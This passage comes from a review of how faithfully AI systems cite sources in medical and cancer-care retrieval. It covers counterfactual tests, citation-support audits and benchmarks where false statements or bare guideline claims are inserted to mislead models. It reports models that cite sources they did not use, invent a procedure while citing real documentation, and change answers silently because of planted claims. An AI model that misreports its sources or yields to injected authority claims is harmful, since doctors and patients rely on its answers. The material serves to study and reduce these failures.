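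A recommendation can be correct even if no single source contains it. For example, one document may recommend a drug for a mutation, while another warns against that drug in patients with heart disease. Together, they may imply that a patient with both the mutation and heart disease needs a different drug. Citations can support the two premises, but the doctor has to check the reasoning separately.

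Chen and colleagues' system also retrieves community summaries, which add another step. A summary may draw on many documents, so its provenance can be a long list that doesn't show which document supports which sentence. If the summary leaves out the colorectal exception, an answer can match the summary exactly and still contradict a document on the list.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors of this kind in AI-Q, a system in which one model takes research notes and another writes the report. In one case, the note-taking model made up a procedure for Google's cloud software and cited the real documentation for it. In another, the final sentence summarised the notes accurately and repeated their citations, so it passed a check against the notes. Catching an error that is already in the notes, or in a community summary, requires checking against the original document.

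### Testing whether the model used the source

A citation is faithful if the cited item influenced the answer, so testing faithfulness means changing what the model receives. A tester can remove the cited item, alter it, or plant words from the answer in another document.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove each retrieved document in turn and have the model answer again. They score the document's influence as

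$$\phi = 0.8\,\Delta_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{citations}}$$

where the two terms measure how much the words of the answer and the set of citations change. In one example, a cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. That sounds alarming, but the method usually labels about half of the documents influential, because it sets the threshold at the median score unless that falls below a minimum. A harmless change of wording also counts as influence. Faizan and Alharthi did not run the removal test on their full set of 7,405 questions, so they have no overall rate.

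Removal also works poorly when sources overlap. If both the FDA notice and the NCCN guideline recommend encorafenib with cetuximab, the answer may stay the same after one is removed, even if the model relied on it. The answer may also stay the same because the model learned it in training. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how well removing single passages separates claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. Given one of each, the method ranked them correctly only 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

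In their main test, Abbas and colleagues instead replaced a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. The answer showed whether the model had used the passages (the new number) or its memory (the old one). In one case, they changed the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. In another, the model dated the first iPhone to 1967, which matched the altered passages but was false.

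Across six small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from the model's memory. Among the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, about the same share as for claims based on the passages. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing from a citation about whether the model had used the source.

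The measured rate depends on how believable the change is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the smaller change gives a better estimate. Qwen2.5-14B often gave the altered number with a note that the source looked wrong, which is arguably what a doctor would want. Abbas and colleagues counted those answers as using the source.

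The tester also has to change every copy of the fact. In an early version of the test, the original number remained in some passage titles, and Qwen2.5-7B appeared to answer from memory 18.7% of the time. The figure fell to 8.2% after the team changed the titles too. In a cancer graph, a tester would have to change the link, any node descriptions that repeat it, and the community summary.

Qwen2.5-7B ignored the altered passages for 13.2% of the facts it could produce without any passages, compared with 2.9% of the others. In oncology, the risk may therefore be greatest when a new guideline has just replaced a long-established treatment. These tests used general-knowledge questions and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current clinical tools. But a hospital could run the same test on a commercial model, since it only requires editing the retrieved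 material and asking again.

### Where the 57% figure comes from

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026), which introduces the AuthorityBench benchmark, states that models add up to 57% of citations in RAG systems after generating the answer. It credits this finding to *FACTUM*, by Dassen and colleagues, but *FACTUM* does not report it. *FACTUM* only mentions post-rationalization in passing and cites Wallat and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is the source of the number. The reference to *FACTUM* is therefore real and relevant, but it doesn't support the claim.

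Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, the model received five passages:

1. The model wrote an answer with citations.
2. The team copied a cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, and added it to the end of another passage.
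3. The model answered again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The team checked whether the model now cited that passage for the same phrase.

The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had originally judged the passage relevant but had not cited it, 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was random. The 57% therefore measures how often planting a phrase led to a citation under the most favourable condition, not the share of ordinary citations that the model added afterwards. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes it as a share of citations.

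The percentage also leaves out cases where the phrase did not reappear in the second answer. It reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases, so the figure would be roughly 36% to 40% if all cases were included.

The experiment also doesn't directly show when the model selected its citations. Cohere's prompt has Command R+ write an answer without citations and then a version with them, so the citations are always written after an answer. But the model has the passages from the start and may have used them for both versions.

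Khan and Bhuyan, whose Heath Ledger example came from the same kind of test, got much lower figures with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Counting every case, the citation moved to a relevant but uncited passage 14.0% of the time on Natural Questions and 2.9% to 14.8% of the time on three other datasets. The model, the choice of phrase and the counting rule all differed from the original, so the gap has several possible causes. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it could just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

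They also ran the test on three models that other teams had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the base model, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The study could have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points. The reward depended on the answer and, for one model, also on its search steps, so citing the wrong passage did not reduce it.

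## How often the cited source supports the claim

Anyone who has the source can check whether it supports the sentence, but finding out whether the model used the source requires an experiment. The check for support is the same whether the model cited the source while writing or the system added the citation afterwards.

### Scoring a five-sentence answer

Studies usually report one or both of two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their statement:

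$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{all statements}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that help to support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

A doctor who checks the answer will find unsupported claims if recall is low, and will waste time on documents that don't help if precision is low.

Suppose a system writes five sentences about a patient whose metastatic colorectal cancer carries BRAF V600E and has progressed on chemotherapy:

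| Sentence | Sources cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA has approved encorafenib with cetuximab for previously treated patients. | FDA notice of 2020; melanoma trial of vemurafenib | Yes, but the melanoma trial adds nothing |
| In the BEACON trial, 20% of patients responded to the two drugs. | BEACON report | Yes |
| Patients on the two drugs live for a median of 30.3 months. | FDA notice of 2026 | No, the figure is for untreated patients who also had chemotherapy |
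| Vemurafenib alone rarely shrinks these tumours, and in cell lines the receptor EGFR restores the growth signal. | Trial in 21 patients; cell-line study | Yes, each source supports half |
| About 10% of metastatic colorectal cancers carry the mutation. | None | No |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations help, so precision is 67%. Under a stricter rule that each source must support the whole sentence by itself, both sources for the fourth sentence would fail and precision would drop to 33%.

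Neither measure reflects how much harm an error could do. The third and fifth sentences each lower recall by 20 points, although the third would mislead a doctor about how long the patient might live and the fifth is true and harmless.

"Citation precision" also has other meanings in recent work. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), which tests retrieval from medical knowledge graphs, defines it as the share of cited links that GPT-4o judged relevant to the patient's disease risk. A link can pass that test even if its source document doesn't support it. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) checks claims against patient records. Its claim-level precision counts a claim without a usable citation as a failure, so the measure is closer to recall as defined here.

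### SourceCheckup

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 medical questions and checked the answers with SourceCheckup, a pipeline that compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

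The preprint, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) released as *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, sets out the steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from a page on the Mayo Clinic's website, an article in UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) or a post on Reddit's AskDocs forum.
2. The model under test answers in two or three sentences and lists web links.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate medical statements.
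4. Software downloads the linked pages.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every page. A statement counts as supported if at least one page contains the evidence for it.

These results depend on how reliably GPT-4 judged the pairs. Three doctors judged 284 of them, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another (85.2% on average). Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs in which GPT-4 had found no support, all from answers by GPT-4 with web search, and agreed with it on 105. Because this second check covered only sources GPT-4 had rejected, it couldn't show how often GPT-4 had accepted a source that it should have rejected.

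The counting rule accepts a statement if any page in the answer's list supports it, so a doctor who opens only the link beside a sentence might find less support than the score implies. The rule is also strict, because a single page must support the whole statement. The fourth sentence about vemurafenib would fail if GPT-4 didn't split it, since no page supports all of it.

The preprint covered 1,200 questions and five models, which the team queried in January 2024. GPT-4 with web search did best, with 99.2% of its links working and only 4% of those supporting nothing in the answer. But 30.6% of its statements had no support, which a study that reported only whether links were useful would have missed. The four models without search did much worse, with between 41% and 69% of their links working.

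How often the sources supported an answer depended heavily on the type of question. When GPT-4 with web search answered questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, its sources fully supported close to 80% of the answers, compared with only around 30% for questions from Reddit. A cancer tool with a closed library of guidelines would probably be closer to the Mayo Clinic rate on routine questions, but may be closer to the Reddit rate for a patient with an unusual combination of conditions.

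### Unsupported statements cluster

If statements were supported independently of one another, their probabilities would multiply, as with the links in a graph path. GPT-4 with web search averaged 6.18 statements per answer in the preprint, with 69.4% supported:

$$0.694^{6.18} \approx 0.10$$

About 10% of the answers should therefore have been fully supported, but the measured share was 54.3%. For GPT-4 without search, the same calculation gives 3%, compared with a measured 22.7%. Answers vary in length, which raises the expected figures somewhat, but this variation is unlikely to explain such large gaps because the models were told to write two or three sentences. Unsupported statements evidently cluster in particular answers.

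Part of the reason is that GPT-4 with web search gave no source in over 20% of its answers, so every statement in those answers failed. If the share was exactly 20% and these answers were as long as the rest, then about 87% of the statements in the other answers had support. If each of those statements had the same chance of support, independent of the others, 42% of the other answers would be fully supported, but the measured share works out at 68%. Unsupported statements therefore still cluster in certain answers, probably because sources are harder to find for some questions.

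On the same assumptions, about 13% of all statements in the answers with sources lacked support. Counting only the answers that had at least one unsupported statement, the share was about 41%, so a doctor who finds one unsupported statement has good reason to check the rest of that answer more carefully.

### Newer models and exact quotes

All the models in SourceCheckup are now out of date. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested fourteen more recent ones. Its questions were about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, so the results are only indirect evidence about cancer.

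GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from particular sections of four American guidelines. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then chose the relevant sections for each question, and every model received the same sections. The prompt required an exact quote from the guideline after each claim. Software checked the quotes against the text, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether the quotes alone were enough to support the claim. Finally, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the sections the model had received for evidence missing from the quotes.

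The table gives the results for seven of the models, as shares of all their claims.

| Model | Had an exact quote | Fully supported by the quotes | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
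| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5's 37.1% mostly reflects quotes that were too short. In one example, the model advised telling a patient about low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the week, so a doctor couldn't confirm the timing without reading more of the section, and might be able to after reading all of it. The last column is therefore closer to what people usually mean by citation support, while the middle column shows how much a reader can verify from the quote alone.

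Claude Opus 5 also wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, so its quotes had more to cover. Sentence length explains only part of the difference, since GPT-5.4 did better on short, medium and long sentences alike. Most models improved, by varying amounts, when Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked for quotes that covered every point in the sentence.

The most common fault by far was adding a detail that the quote lacks. For cancer, a more worrying fault is applying a recommendation to a wider group of patients than the quote does, such as when a model omits that an approval excludes colorectal cancer. Across the fourteen models, the judge found this second fault in 115 of 7,049 claims with an exact quote, or about 1.6%. It found two outright contradictions.

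Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 cases without knowing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge about as well as with each other, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.86 and 0.81 against the judge (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The main results don't check the search for missing evidence against human labels, so the last column is less certain than the middle one.

The last column is also the fairest comparison with SourceCheckup, which searched whole pages. On that basis, the cited sources supported between 82% and 93% of claims from the larger models of 2026, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4 with web search in early 2024. Models have probably improved, but the tests differ too much to show by how much. SourceCheckup's models had to find sources on the open web, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied the sections and wrote questions that the guidelines could answer, which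 they describe as close to a best case.

Although the cited sources supported 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims, many of its answers would still contain at least one unsupported claim. It made about three claims per answer, so if its failures were independent, about 62% of its answers would be fully supported. That share would be higher if the failures were clustered in the same answers. The same calculation gives about 83% for GPT-5.4, which made fewer claims per answer and had a higher percentage of them supported.

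### OpenEvidence: real references, untested claims

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that the clinical tool OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 standard prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, but three abstracts had attribution errors. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

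OpenEvidence therefore appears to have nearly eliminated invented references. But as Lotan and colleagues state, the audit did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims. Its near-perfect result corresponds to the 99.2% for working links in SourceCheckup, and the system with that score still left 30.6% of its statements unsupported. OpenEvidence may do much better, but the audit can't show whether it does.

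There is some evidence that cited sources don't always support the claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven early studies, lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the tool's limitations, but its summary gives no rate. The citations are also hard to check because there are an average of 33 per prompt. Few doctors will open them all, and a long list of respected journals may discourage them from opening any.

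### Two systems for cancer

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4 with oncology tools. The model could analyse scans and tissue slides, query OncoKB, search the web and retrieve passages from about 6,800 medical documents, including European, American and German cancer guidelines. Four experts assessed its answers on 20 simulated patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system.

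The experts found that 194 of the 257 citations (75.5%) matched the statements they were cited for, 59 were unrelated, and four conflicted with them. The 75.5% figure measures citation precision. The study doesn't report recall, so it's unclear how many of the agent's statements had adequate support.

Ferber and colleagues call these findings promising because so few citations conflicted with the text. That is reassuring, but almost a quarter of the citations were unrelated, and an unrelated source doesn't help a doctor verify a treatment plan.

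The paper's abstract also reports correct conclusions in "91.0% of cases", but these cases are statements (223 of 245), not patients. Of the other 22, the experts judged 16 wrong and six potentially harmful. Those 22 statements could have been spread across all 20 patients' answers or confined to two or three, and the percentage would be the same. A hospital would need to know how many complete plans were free of errors.

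A smaller, older model performed much worse. Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, used Llama-2-7b-chat to suggest treatments for real patients at a hospital in Tübingen, Germany. A molecular tumour board is a meeting of specialists who choose treatments based on a tumour's mutations. The software searched PubMed for each patient's cancer and mutation, and the model wrote 40 responses with references.

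About 17% of the references did not exist. Board members judged 87% of the real ones irrelevant to the case when software wrote the queries, and 68% when a clinician wrote them. One response cited a 1999 paper on the crystal structure of the protein RhoA as evidence about resistance to drugs that target HER2, a receptor found on some breast and stomach cancers. The paper is real, but its title alone should make a doctor doubt its relevance.

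A doctor would sometimes have done better to read the model's references than to read its advice. In 45% of the responses, at least one cited article contained the treatment that the board had recommended, but only 25% of the responses named that treatment.

Llama-2-7b is far weaker than any model a clinic would choose now, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current tools perform. The difference between the two query methods is more likely to hold for current tools, because even a strong model depends on what the search returns.

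### Irrelevant citations beside true statements

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of a text retrieval system. The experts made 80,502 judgements on answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

The search returned 16 passages per question. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one fact that a correct answer had to contain. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. GPT-4o selected passages better than chance, but only 41% of those it cited were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. On average, it cited 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per answer.

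The 41% differs from citation precision as defined earlier, because a passage might support the sentence that cites it and still count as irrelevant if that sentence was a side detail the answer didn't need. The share of citations that support their sentences could therefore be higher than 41%.

Retrieval did not make the answers more accurate either. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors was 68% without retrieval and six percentage points lower with it. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query improved GPT-4o's scores on two difficult exam sets but not on three easier ones.

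Kim and colleagues also checked whether each statement was true and grouped the results by the kind of source cited:

| Source cited for the statement | GPT-4o: statements that were true | Llama-3.1-8B: statements that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Reference the model supplied itself | 96.4% | 85.0% |

A citation's relevance was almost useless for predicting whether GPT-4o's statement was true. The model had presumably learned most of these facts in training and would have written them whatever the search returned. Relevance was a better predictor for the smaller model, whose statements were wrong 6.2% of the time with a relevant citation and 14.5% of the time without one.

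Bad citations matter even when the model is good. GPT-4o answered about 19 out of 20 of these questions correctly, but a model may be much less accurate on a recent drug approval or a rare mutation, and the doctor may not know the answer either. Without a supporting source, there is no good way to find the error.

### Supported statements that are wrong for the patient

One of the Tübingen patients had a cancer where the oesophagus meets the stomach, with extra copies of ERBB2, the gene for HER2. The board recommended trastuzumab deruxtecan, partly because the patient had already received trastuzumab, an older drug against the same target. The model's query contained only the cancer and the mutation, not the earlier treatment.

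Suppose this patient had already had trastuzumab, and a model recommended it again, citing a trial in which it helped people with newly diagnosed HER2-positive stomach cancer. The recommendation would be wrong because of the earlier treatment, but the answer would score 100% on both precision and recall because the trial supports everything it says about the drug's benefits. Even a doctor who read the whole trial report would need to check the patient's record to find the mistake.

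*CliniCARE-Bench* uses scoring that guards against some of these mistakes. A claim about a patient passes only if the cited evidence comes from the right patient and hospital visit and the timing is consistent. Such a rule would catch a system that took the mention of trastuzumab from another patient's notes, but not one that had never received the treatment history.

Knowledge graphs have the same problem. *Cite What You Explore* scored 40,000 observations for support and for relevance to the patient, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.228. Of the observations in the top half for support, 42% were in the bottom half for relevance, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. A system that chose citations by strength of support alone would often cite sound evidence that has little relevance to the patient.

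## How citations change a language model's own judgement

A source's name can affect a language model's answer, separately from the effect citations have on readers' trust. When a search returns a record marked "NCCN guideline", the model receives that name along with the claim. It may then repeat a wrong claim because of the name, or reject a correct one because the reference looks odd.

An experiment can isolate the effect of a citation by keeping the claim the same and changing only the citation. It needs both true and false claims, because a model that accepted every cited claim would get all the true ones right and all the false ones wrong.

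### True and false claims with real and invented citations

Khurana and colleagues released AuthorityBench in June 2026. It has 220,564 prompts built from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The general-knowledge claims came from a collection already labelled true or false. The team made the other claims from multiple-choice questions, joining a question to its correct answer for a true claim and to a wrong answer for a false one. They then added a citation with an author, a venue such as a journal, and a year. Half of the citations were real and half were invented, for both true and false claims.

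Seven models responded to the prompts and to the same claims without citations. Three small models ran on the full set and the other four on a balanced sample of 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct label for each claim and marked each response as hallucinated or not. Khurana and colleagues define hallucination as plausible but factually incorrect content. Hallucinated responses are listed as errors in the table.

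| Model | Errors on true claims with invented citations | Change from uncited true claims (points) | Errors on uncited false claims | Effect of invented citations on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.29 | 39.9% | Fewer errors |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.64 | 21.0% | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +14.98 | 17.0% | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.20 | 11.2% | More errors |
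| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.81 | 21.5% | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.66 | 42.2% | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.23 | 19.4% | No clear change |

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.57 points. The paper describes true claims with invented citations as the worst condition for every model, but in its own figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation.

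The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. Error rates varied by 0.53 to 3.68 points across four levels of prestige, and no model's errors rose or fell steadily with prestige. The citation's wording mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was the worst or second-worst format for five models, while giving only an author and year was the least harmful for six.

### Doubting a true claim

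Rejecting a true claim because its citation looks invented is a different error from accepting a false claim because it has a citation. The three models that made fewer errors on false claims when a citation was added also had the three largest increases in errors on true ones. We would expect this pattern if a citation made these models more likely to reject any claim.

If every response either accepts or rejects the claim, the changes in error rates can be split into a shift towards rejection and a loss of accuracy:

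$$\text{shift} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{true}} - \Delta_{\text{false}}}{2} \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{true}} + \Delta_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{false}}$ are the changes in errors on true and false claims. For Claude Haiku 4.5, errors rose by 14.98 points on true claims and fell by 6.52 on false ones, which gives a shift of 10.8 points and a loss of 4.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shift is about 18 points and the loss about 4. The paper is not explicit about the baseline for false claims, but uncited false claims fit its overall results best. If that is the baseline, most of the increase in these two models' errors on true claims is extra doubt, and the rest is a reduced ability to tell true claims from false ones.

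Some of that doubt may be justified. A citation counts as "real" in this test if the publication exists, whether or not it supports the claim. The medical claims came from exam questions and the real medical citations from a separate collection of research papers. Half of all citations came from a different field than the claim. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with legal citations, but on 35.7% of those with citations from other fields. But mismatched fields can't explain everything, since they made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5.

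The judge, Qwen3-8B, is another source of uncertainty. It is a small, 8-billion-parameter model that could not check whether a source existed and had to give a single yes-or-no label. It might give the same label to a response that denied a true fact and to one that only called the reference unverifiable. On general knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate for true claims with invented citations was 77.4%, but it seems unlikely that the model denied three quarters of these simple facts. Two researchers labelled 1,500 responses as a check, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.83, but it doesn't make clear whether this measures their agreement with the judge or with each other.

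### What AuthorityBench found for medicine

Medicine contributed 30,000 of the claims, but Khurana and colleagues discuss it much less than general knowledge or law. They report that the effect of citations on medical claims depended on how much room each model had to get worse. Prestige had no consistent effect here either. In the three models tested on the full set, error rates within any field differed by at most 2.4 points between prestige levels.

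Gemma 3 4B made more errors on medical claims when the citation came from another field. The paper gives the difference as 0.8 points in one passage and at least 5 in another, without explaining the discrepancy.

Khurana and colleagues conclude that their results have a "direct" implication for RAG, that citations make models less accurate on claims they would otherwise handle correctly. This goes beyond what their experiment tested, because the prompts named a source but contained none of its text, so the models had no evidence to compare with the claim. In RAG, the model receives a passage and usually writes its own claim from it. The experiment supports a narrower warning against attaching a bare reference to a claim and asking a model whether the claim is true.

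### Tests that use only false claims

AuthorityBench extends FalseCite, an earlier benchmark of about 82,000 false claims about general knowledge and science. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) gave these claims to three older models without a citation, with a random one, and with one that matched the topic.

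| Model | No citation | Random citation | Matching citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

The percentages are shares of responses that GPT-4.1 marked as hallucinated. GPT-4.1 was right only 75.2% of the time on a separate hallucination test. A judge that wrongly marked a quarter of good answers as hallucinated would give a model that never hallucinated a rate of about 25%, close to GPT-4o-mini's rate without citations. Judging errors are less likely to explain the jump to 63.6%, unless the citations also influenced the judge. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 accepted a cited claim that the Golden State Warriors play only in California, on the grounds that their home games are there.

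FalseCite has no true claims, so it can't show whether citations made the models worse overall. Its result for false claims also doesn't hold for every newer model. In AuthorityBench, invented citations reduced errors on false claims in three of the seven models.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that models deferred much more to a vaguer source. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that gave a wrong answer "according to the verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and a "verified source" the most.

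The results may differ from AuthorityBench's partly because Kumar and Chopra asked questions instead of presenting claims. The source may also matter, because a specific article by an unfamiliar author includes details that could count against it, while "the verified source" includes no details to check. "NCCN guideline" is probably closer to "the verified source" in this respect.

Kumar and Chopra also examined the internal signals of the open models. In three of them, suppressing the signal associated with a named source reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while suppressing the signal associated with a user's opinion reduced it by at most 11 points. Training a model not to agree with its users may therefore leave its deference to sources largely intact.

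### When two sources disagree

A graph search may return two records that conflict, such as an old approval and a new one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied which source models prefer in such cases. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth. Because the facts were invented, the models could not know the answer from training. The measure was the change in the probability of choosing answer $A$ when the tables had named sources:

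$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{named sources}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

This doesn't necessarily contradict AuthorityBench's finding that prestige had no effect. Schuster and colleagues compared two sources for a fact that the model could not check, so preferring the government agency was a sensible way to choose. AuthorityBench gave only one source, for a fact that the model often knew.

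All 13 models reversed that preference when Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice and the government's once. The average shift was 30 points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Listing two social media users above a single table moved the preference by only about 6 points, so the models responded mainly to the repeated text. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. Training a small model further and prompting it about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

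Graphs also repeat facts, so an outdated recommendation might appear in a link, a node's description and a community summary, while a new approval appears in only one record. The models in this test had at most 72 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so a current clinical model may be less susceptible.

### A guideline's name beside a medical claim

Medical experiments more closely resemble retrieval from a knowledge graph. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a false statement to medical questions and recorded how often models abandoned answers they got right without it. The statement was attributed to a patient, to an authority such as a guideline or hospital protocol, or to no named source. Across 11 model configurations, a single false statement lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%.

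In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared the false medical statements with bare assertions, such as "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B," on 8,627 of the same questions. The bare assertions had more effect. GPT-5.4 chose the targeted wrong option 5.2% of the time with nothing added, 21.5% with a false medical statement, and 48.6% with a bare assertion.

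| Test | Patient | No named source | Guideline or other authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 11 configurations: correct answers lost after a false statement | 18.5% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad, GPT-5.4: rise in choosing the wrong option after a bare assertion | 4 points | 53 points | 71 points |

Naming an authority added about 4 points when the statement had medical content and 18 when it had none, so models may rely more on the name when they have no other information to judge. But each question came with only one kind of source, so the columns compare different questions, with different mixes of false statements. The patient statements included many of the least persuasive kind. Zhou and colleagues reassigned the sources in part of their test and got similar overall results.

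A doctor would often have no sign that the assertion had influenced the answer. In a subset of questions where the assertion had no named source, GPT-5.4 did not mention it in 87% of its answers, and 61% of those answers were wrong.

RAG is also supposed to make a model follow a guideline over its memory. One of the false statements in these tests was that revised guidelines had shortened the minimum duration of a manic episode to five days. If the guidelines really had changed, a model that ignored the statement would be giving outdated advice. Abbas and colleagues found this opposite fault in their tests with altered dates. A model that never followed a claim it couldn't verify would score well on MedMisBench but would fail to apply a new guideline.

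Whether deference helps depends on how often the source is right. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) added endorsements from people of different ranks to exam questions. In one set of medical results, a board-certified physician's endorsement raised accuracy by 0.381 when it was correct and lowered it by 0.356 when it was wrong. First-year medical students had almost no effect either way. If the physician is right with probability $q$, the expected change in accuracy is

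$$0.381q - 0.356(1-q)$$

which is positive when $q$ is above about 0.48. At the 47.6% accuracy that Hu and colleagues measured for the best-fitting facts from their diabetes guideline, deference would gain nothing. At the 94% of their core tier, the same formula gives a gain of 0.34. Exam endorsements are not graph records, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a trusted name can be helpful on an accurate graph and worthless on a poor one.

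The reasons given for an answer can influence a language model more than the rank of the person giving them. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 308 clinical cases. When GPT-4o was wrong, a specialist who gave only the right answer corrected it 36.4% of the time. A medical student who also gave sound reasons corrected it 58.0% of the time, and a specialist with the same reasons 89.8%. Invented reasons also influenced the models, changing a correct answer to a wrong one in about 30% of cases.

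### When the model also receives evidence

Language models often accept false statements placed inside realistic documents. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 20 models read real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted. They accepted it 46.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for health myths from Reddit. The two sets contained different claims, and models may have seen rebuttals of popular myths in training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the source alone. Across the whole study, adding an expert's endorsement raised acceptance only slightly, to 34.6%, according to Medical Brief.

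Evidence for the correct answer helps much more than a warning that the added material might be false, which reduced the share of correct answers lost by only 10 to 14 points in the three models tested. In a second version of their test, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a true statement supporting the right option along with false ones for all the others, and the share lost fell from 51.5% to 18.7%. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources reduced its losses on a set of very hard questions from 81.5% to 16.1%, but a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, still lost 40.7%.

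*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that retrieved material substantially improved answers to questions based on systematic reviews, which also counts against a general claim that citations harm RAG. The study did not isolate the effect of the source's name, since the models received the evidence as well.

### Graph records with a guideline's name

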